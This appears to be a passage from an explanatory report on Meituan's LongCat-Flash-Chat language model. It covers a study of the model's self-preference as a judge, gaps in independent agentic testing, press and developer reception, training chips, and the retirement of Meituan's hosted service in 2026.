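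LongCat chose its own answer in 74.1% of 1,311 pairs. As a baseline, the researchers gave it pairs of equally good answers by other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. It chose the target both times in 43.4% of these pairs. The difference between the two rates, 0.307 (95% interval 0.259 to 0.350), is the measure of self-preference. LongCat's was the highest of the 20 models, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2's at 0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, which means it favoured other models' answers over its own.

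LongCat was also the best of the 20 models at recognising a clearly better answer. Given 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, it chose correctly in 87, narrowly ahead of one Qwen3 model with 86 and four other models with 85. A developer who checked only LongCat's accuracy before using it to grade text would miss the bias.

The researchers reduced the bias by asking the judge to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority verdict. This cut LongCat's self-preference by 69.9%, to about 0.09.

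"Self-preference" may be too strong a name for what Yang and colleagues measured. Answers that GPT-5 and Gemini scored as equal may differ in quality by other standards. The same stable preferences may shape both LongCat's answers and its judgments, without LongCat recognising its own work. The researchers acknowledge that their measure depends on the two scoring models, and that they couldn't fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of related models.

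In this experiment, which Meituan didn't run, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated LongCat's answers as having what the researchers call strong average quality. This makes it more plausible that LongCat's high ArenaHard score comes from a difference between how models and people judge answers than from a mistake in Meituan's testing.

### The missing agentic tests

None of these tests checked Meituan's claims about agents. LMArena's voters compare single replies or conversations, and the Chengdu study used one-turn prompts. An independent run of τ²-Bench would be the most useful additional test, because Meituan's lead on that benchmark came only from its telecom tasks.

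Among other public leaderboards for related skills, SWE-rebench tests whether models can repair real software, and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests whether they call functions correctly. The current version of the Berkeley test gives 40% of its weight to agentic tasks such as web search and memory, and 30% to multi-turn conversations, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL* (2026). A good score on the Berkeley test would support a general claim about tool use better than a good score on a customer-service test.

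A new result on Terminal-Bench would be harder to compare with Meituan's because the test is now at version 2.1 and its leaderboard ranks each combination of a model and the agent program that runs it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% with one program and 80.4% with another, though the margins of error overlap.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on many companies' models, may never have scored LongCat-Flash-Chat. In May 2026, *LongCat*, the firm's page on Meituan's models, listed only LongCat-Flash-Lite, which scored 24 on its Intelligence Index. But the page covers Meituan's current models, so an older score could have been removed.

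Results for later models with similar names are easy to mistake for results for LongCat-Flash-Chat. In June 2026, lmlearning.cn's *Text Generation Arena 文本生成模型排行榜*, another copy of the LMArena board, ranked longcat-flash-chat-2602-exp 59th, with a score of 1436 ± 5. That is a later, proprietary model, and its score doesn't show how the weights Meituan released in September 2025 perform. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601* (2026), a profile on a leaderboard for the agent program OpenClaw, records 38 passes on 102 tasks for a related reasoning model from January 2026.

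Some ranking sites give the impression of more outside testing than there has been. Codesota ranks the model 55th out of 81 on SWE-Bench-Verified, with a score of 60.4%, under a heading about where it "actually performs". The score is Meituan's own published figure. Codesota links to a source and shows no sign of having rerun the test, so its listing is not a second measurement. The SWE-Bench-Verified rank depends on which other scores the site has collected, and companies often run this test with different agent programs and settings. The site also derives an average rank for "Agentic AI" from this single score.

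## How did the press and developers receive the model?

The press mostly repeated Meituan's figures, while developers focused more on the model's design and speed. Several writers were surprised that a food delivery company had built it, though Meituan had been spending on AI since 2023. Business reporters tended to see the company as one more entrant in a crowded market.

### Press coverage in September 2025

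Caixin Global, the English-language service of a Chinese business news group, reported on 2 September that Meituan had "joined the crowded field" of open-source models. China Economic Review's *Meituan enters open-source AI race*, a summary of the Caixin story, adds that LongCat trailed DeepSeek, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet at coding. This comparison came from Meituan's own results. Caixin ran no tests, but it reported both the weak and the strong scores.

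Other short reports also treated the release as part of a trend. *Chinese delivery giant Meituan unleashes open-source AI model to take on Alibaba*, a brief on the American technology and security site OODA Loop, called Meituan "the latest Chinese Big Tech company" to release such a model. *Meituan Stock (MPNGF) Drops Despite Emerging as Latest Chinese AI Champion*, on the investor site TipRanks, put Meituan on "a growing list of Chinese companies" with models to rival America's. It also credits the South China Morning Post with wording nearly identical to OODA Loop's, so the OODA Loop brief seems to condense an article from that newspaper. KrASIA's *Meituan debuts open-source AI model* (2025) reported the release in two sentences and dated it a day late.

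TipRanks also noted that Meituan's shares fell that day. The fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the model, since fierce competition in Meituan's main business was already sharply reducing its profits.

The fullest analysis was *Meituan open sources LongCat-Flash* (Zhou, 2025), published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn on 5 September. Zhou argued that the model suited Meituan's business, where a single customer request can involve merchants, delivery times, locations, stock and payment rules, each handled by a different system. A model that calls those systems reliably would be "a true process engine" and more useful to Meituan than one that reasons deeply.

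Zhou didn't test the model and praised its scores too generously, calling its AceBench results outstanding when the model came fourth of seven. But Zhou did identify three things a business would need to know before relying on the model, none of which Meituan's benchmark scores measure: whether it recovers when a tool call fails, whether it works reliably under heavy traffic, and what it costs at scale.

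VentureBeat, an American technology site, covered the model at length in late September, when Meituan released its reasoning model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking. The article asked why Meituan was moving "from food delivery into LLMs". Its answer was that Meituan wanted better AI in its own services and a reputation as a leading technology company. It reported no test of its own and made some mistakes:

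- It described VitaBench, Meituan's delivery and travel test, as a test of biomedical knowledge.
- It credited LongCat-Flash-Chat with beating "several larger closed models", although the companies behind the closed models in Meituan's comparison hadn't disclosed their sizes.
- It suggested that LongCat-Flash-Thinking's safety scores should reassure firms that the model wouldn't add to their risks. Scores for handling harmful requests and misinformation can't show that.

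Western general news outlets seem to have paid the release little attention. *Meituan launches AI agent to boost food delivery business* (2025), a story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star that probably came from Bloomberg, covered Meituan's competition with Alibaba for customers and its new app Xiaomei, which takes food orders by voice. It mentioned LongCat only as the technology behind the app. Lu (2025), in *China’s Meituan Launches Voice Command AI Food App to Fend Off JD.Com*, identified the model as LongCat-Flash-Chat and reported that users needed a code from Meituan to try the app. Meituan had therefore put the model into a trial version of a consumer product within two weeks of releasing it.

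### Was the release a surprise?

In *Another BIG AI from China! LongCat-Flash Chat 560B*, published on the data science site Analytics Vidhya, Madan (2025) wrote that Meituan "has surprised the open-source community". The technology site tech360.tv found it striking that a food delivery company had developed an AI model at all, and took this as a sign of the depth of China's AI industry.

However, Meituan's interest in AI was already public. In 2023 its co-founder Wang Huiwen pledged $50 million to build "China's OpenAI", according to the AI-generated digest attached to the Caixin Global article. He stepped back because of ill health, and Meituan bought his start-up, Light Year, for $281 million, according to OODA Loop. In March 2025 Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, described the company's AI strategy as "proactive offence rather than passive defence". Open Source For You reported that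 by September Meituan also had several AI products, including a coding agent called NoCode, an adviser for business decisions and a hotel management tool.

The market was also crowded, and by the time LongCat-Flash-Chat was released it was normal for a large Chinese internet company to have its own language model. The Caixin digest lists releases from Baidu in March 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance in April, ByteDance again in June, and Moonshot and Alibaba in July.

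Still, Meituan hadn't released a large model to the public before. A commenter on Product Hunt, a site for presenting new products, described the company as "quiet on the foundational model front" in the two years after the Light Year purchase. Developers who followed only published models had little reason to expect this one. It was also unusual for a first release to come so close to established rivals, even though blind votes put it slightly behind most of them. Surprise at the model's quality was more reasonable than surprise that Meituan had built one.

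The surprise appeared mainly on technology sites, whose readers would know DeepSeek and Qwen better than Meituan, while business reporters already knew the company. The tone was not clearly different between Chinese and Western outlets. OODA Loop and TipRanks used much the same framing as Caixin, probably because they relied on a Hong Kong newspaper. However, Zhou's article assumed that Meituan had a use for the model and asked whether it would work there, while VentureBeat first had to explain what Meituan was. These are only a few articles, so any contrast between Chinese and Western coverage is tentative.

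### Developers' reactions

The developer Tim Kellogg was enthusiastic about the model's design but less so about its scores. He wrote that Meituan had compared it with "all the (actual) top models" and that it had done "okay", but that the ideas inside it made it intriguing. His thread dealt mostly with the zero-computation experts and the shortcut that hides communication delays.

A discussion began the same day on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own hardware. According to Tabbit's *Reddit* (2026), a summary by the maker of an AI browser, the original poster had tried the model and was "impressed by the speed", but gave no measurements. Others asked how much memory it needed, whether a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter would be practical, and whether it would be supported by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.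 Some also wondered if they could adjust the average number of activated parameters to trade quality for speed, but Meituan provided no such setting.

Memory was the main concern. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up about 280 gigabytes. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card at the time, the RTX 5090, had 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill nearly nine of them. A few desktop computers had enough memory, such as Apple's Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, and the model might have run at a usable speed on one because it activated only 27 billion parameters per token. But llama.cpp needs new code for each unfamiliar design, and LongCat's use of experts that do nothing was unfamiliar. Most people on the forum could only hope to run the model at home, and no one in the thread reported having done it.

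Companies that rent out servers had an easier time. Vultr, a cloud provider, published instructions for spreading the model over eight Nvidia B200 chips.

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, seems to have largely ignored LongCat-Flash-Chat, though it did discuss LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. Commenters were interested in whether Meituan had used Huawei chips. One tested LongCat-2.0 with a question about nuclear fuel, which it got wrong and two rival models got right. A single question proves little about the model.

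### Which chips trained the model?

Meituan says it ran the finished model on Nvidia H800 chips, but it calls the training chips only "accelerators", which could mean Nvidia's chips or Chinese ones. The difference matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If Meituan had trained a competitive model of this size on Chinese chips in 2025, that would have been evidence that the restrictions were becoming less effective.

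Kellogg thought the export restrictions had influenced the model's design. Nvidia made the H800 for China with slower links between chips to comply with the export rules of the time. Kellogg thought a design so concerned with communication delays was what one would expect "when the US Government locks down compute bandwidth but not compute itself". This is plausible, but any large cluster loses time to communication, and the shortcut came from earlier research, so the design doesn't show which chips Meituan used.

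Later reports don't settle which chips Meituan used for LongCat-Flash. 王, in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, wrote for Wallstreetcn in June 2026 that Meituan had been adapting its work to Chinese chips since 2023, so it could have used some for LongCat-Flash. But Meituan made Chinese chips a selling point of LongCat-2.0 and would have had much the same reason to do so in 2025, so its silence then is mild evidence that LongCat-Flash relied at least partly on Nvidia chips. Still, Meituan is generally reluctant to name suppliers. Even in June 2026 it didn't name the maker of its chips, as Shen reported, and mentioned only that it had used Huawei's software for communication between them.

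### Use of the model, and the end of Meituan's hosted service

People who couldn't run the model themselves could use it through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Meituan opened its own API for LongCat-Flash-Chat on 5 September 2025, according to Tabbit's summary of Meituan's change log, *LongCat Official Change Log* (2026). Four days later the model appeared on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosting companies, and OpenRouter's *Meituan* (2025) shows that one version was free. Another host, Atlas Cloud, charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens around December. The output price is slightly above Meituan's $0.70 cost figure, so the two are at least compatible.

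On 22 December Meituan updated the model behind its API but kept the name "LongCat-Flash-Chat". According to Tabbit, the update doubled the context to 256,000 tokens and improved coding and tool calling. Anyone who tested the model through Meituan's API after that date was probably not testing the downloadable weights released in September.

Meituan retired the hosted model on 29 May 2026, along with five other older LongCat models, and directed users to a preview of LongCat-2.0. Tabbit cautions that it couldn't recheck the original change log, but its account is consistent with OpenRouter, which has listed no provider for LongCat-Flash-Chat since 30 May. The withdrawal is therefore close to certain.

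The weights stayed on Hugging Face, and a copy of Meituan's model page saved in July 2026 showed 71,252 downloads in the previous month. Most or all of that month fell after the hosted service ended, so interest in the weights outlasted the service.

The number of people or companies running the model must be far smaller than the monthly download count. That many complete copies of the uncompressed weights would come to about 80 million gigabytes. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a program that checks the same small file every day adds to the total.

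Because the weights were open, people with the hardware could keep running the model after Meituan retired the service, which is a benefit that supporters of open models claim for them. Everyone else had to find another host or switch models.

### Coverage of later LongCat models

Press coverage of LongCat-2.0 in June and July 2026 focused mainly on Chinese chips. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported that Meituan had trained it on 50,000 Chinese-made processors, and that Huawei and two other chip firms had quickly confirmed their hardware could run it. The table compares how reports from the two years described the company.

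| Date | Report | Description of Meituan | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Caixin Global | "Chinese delivery giant" | Entry into a crowded field |
| September 2025 | TipRanks | "technology group" | Share price and the new model |
| 10 September 2025 | Madan | "food delivery giant" and "Chinese tech giant" | A surprising new model |
| 30 June 2026 | Shen | "food delivery giant" | Training on Chinese chips |
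| 7 July 2026 | Caixin | "Chinese tech giant" | Training on Chinese chips |
| 2 November 2026 | TechNode | No description | New features of LongCat-2.5 |

Caixin's change from "delivery giant" to "tech giant" is weak evidence that the press came to see Meituan differently. Writers were already using both labels in September 2025, and the South China Morning Post still preferred "food delivery giant" in June 2026.

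What the press chose to write about is better evidence that it was no longer surprised to see Meituan building AI models. In November 2026, TechNode reported LongCat-2.5 as an addition to Meituan's "AI model lineup" without explaining why the company had one. The Beijing News presented the same model as progress for "国芯国模", or Chinese models on Chinese chips, and 秦 treated the delivery business as where merchants would use it.

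Meituan's release of an AI model still surprised some users. Zuo, who used Meituan almost every week, wrote in July 2026 that the release of LongCat-2.0 was "a bit surprising, in a good way" (*Meituan open-sources LongCat, a 1.6T MoE reasoning AI model under MIT license*).
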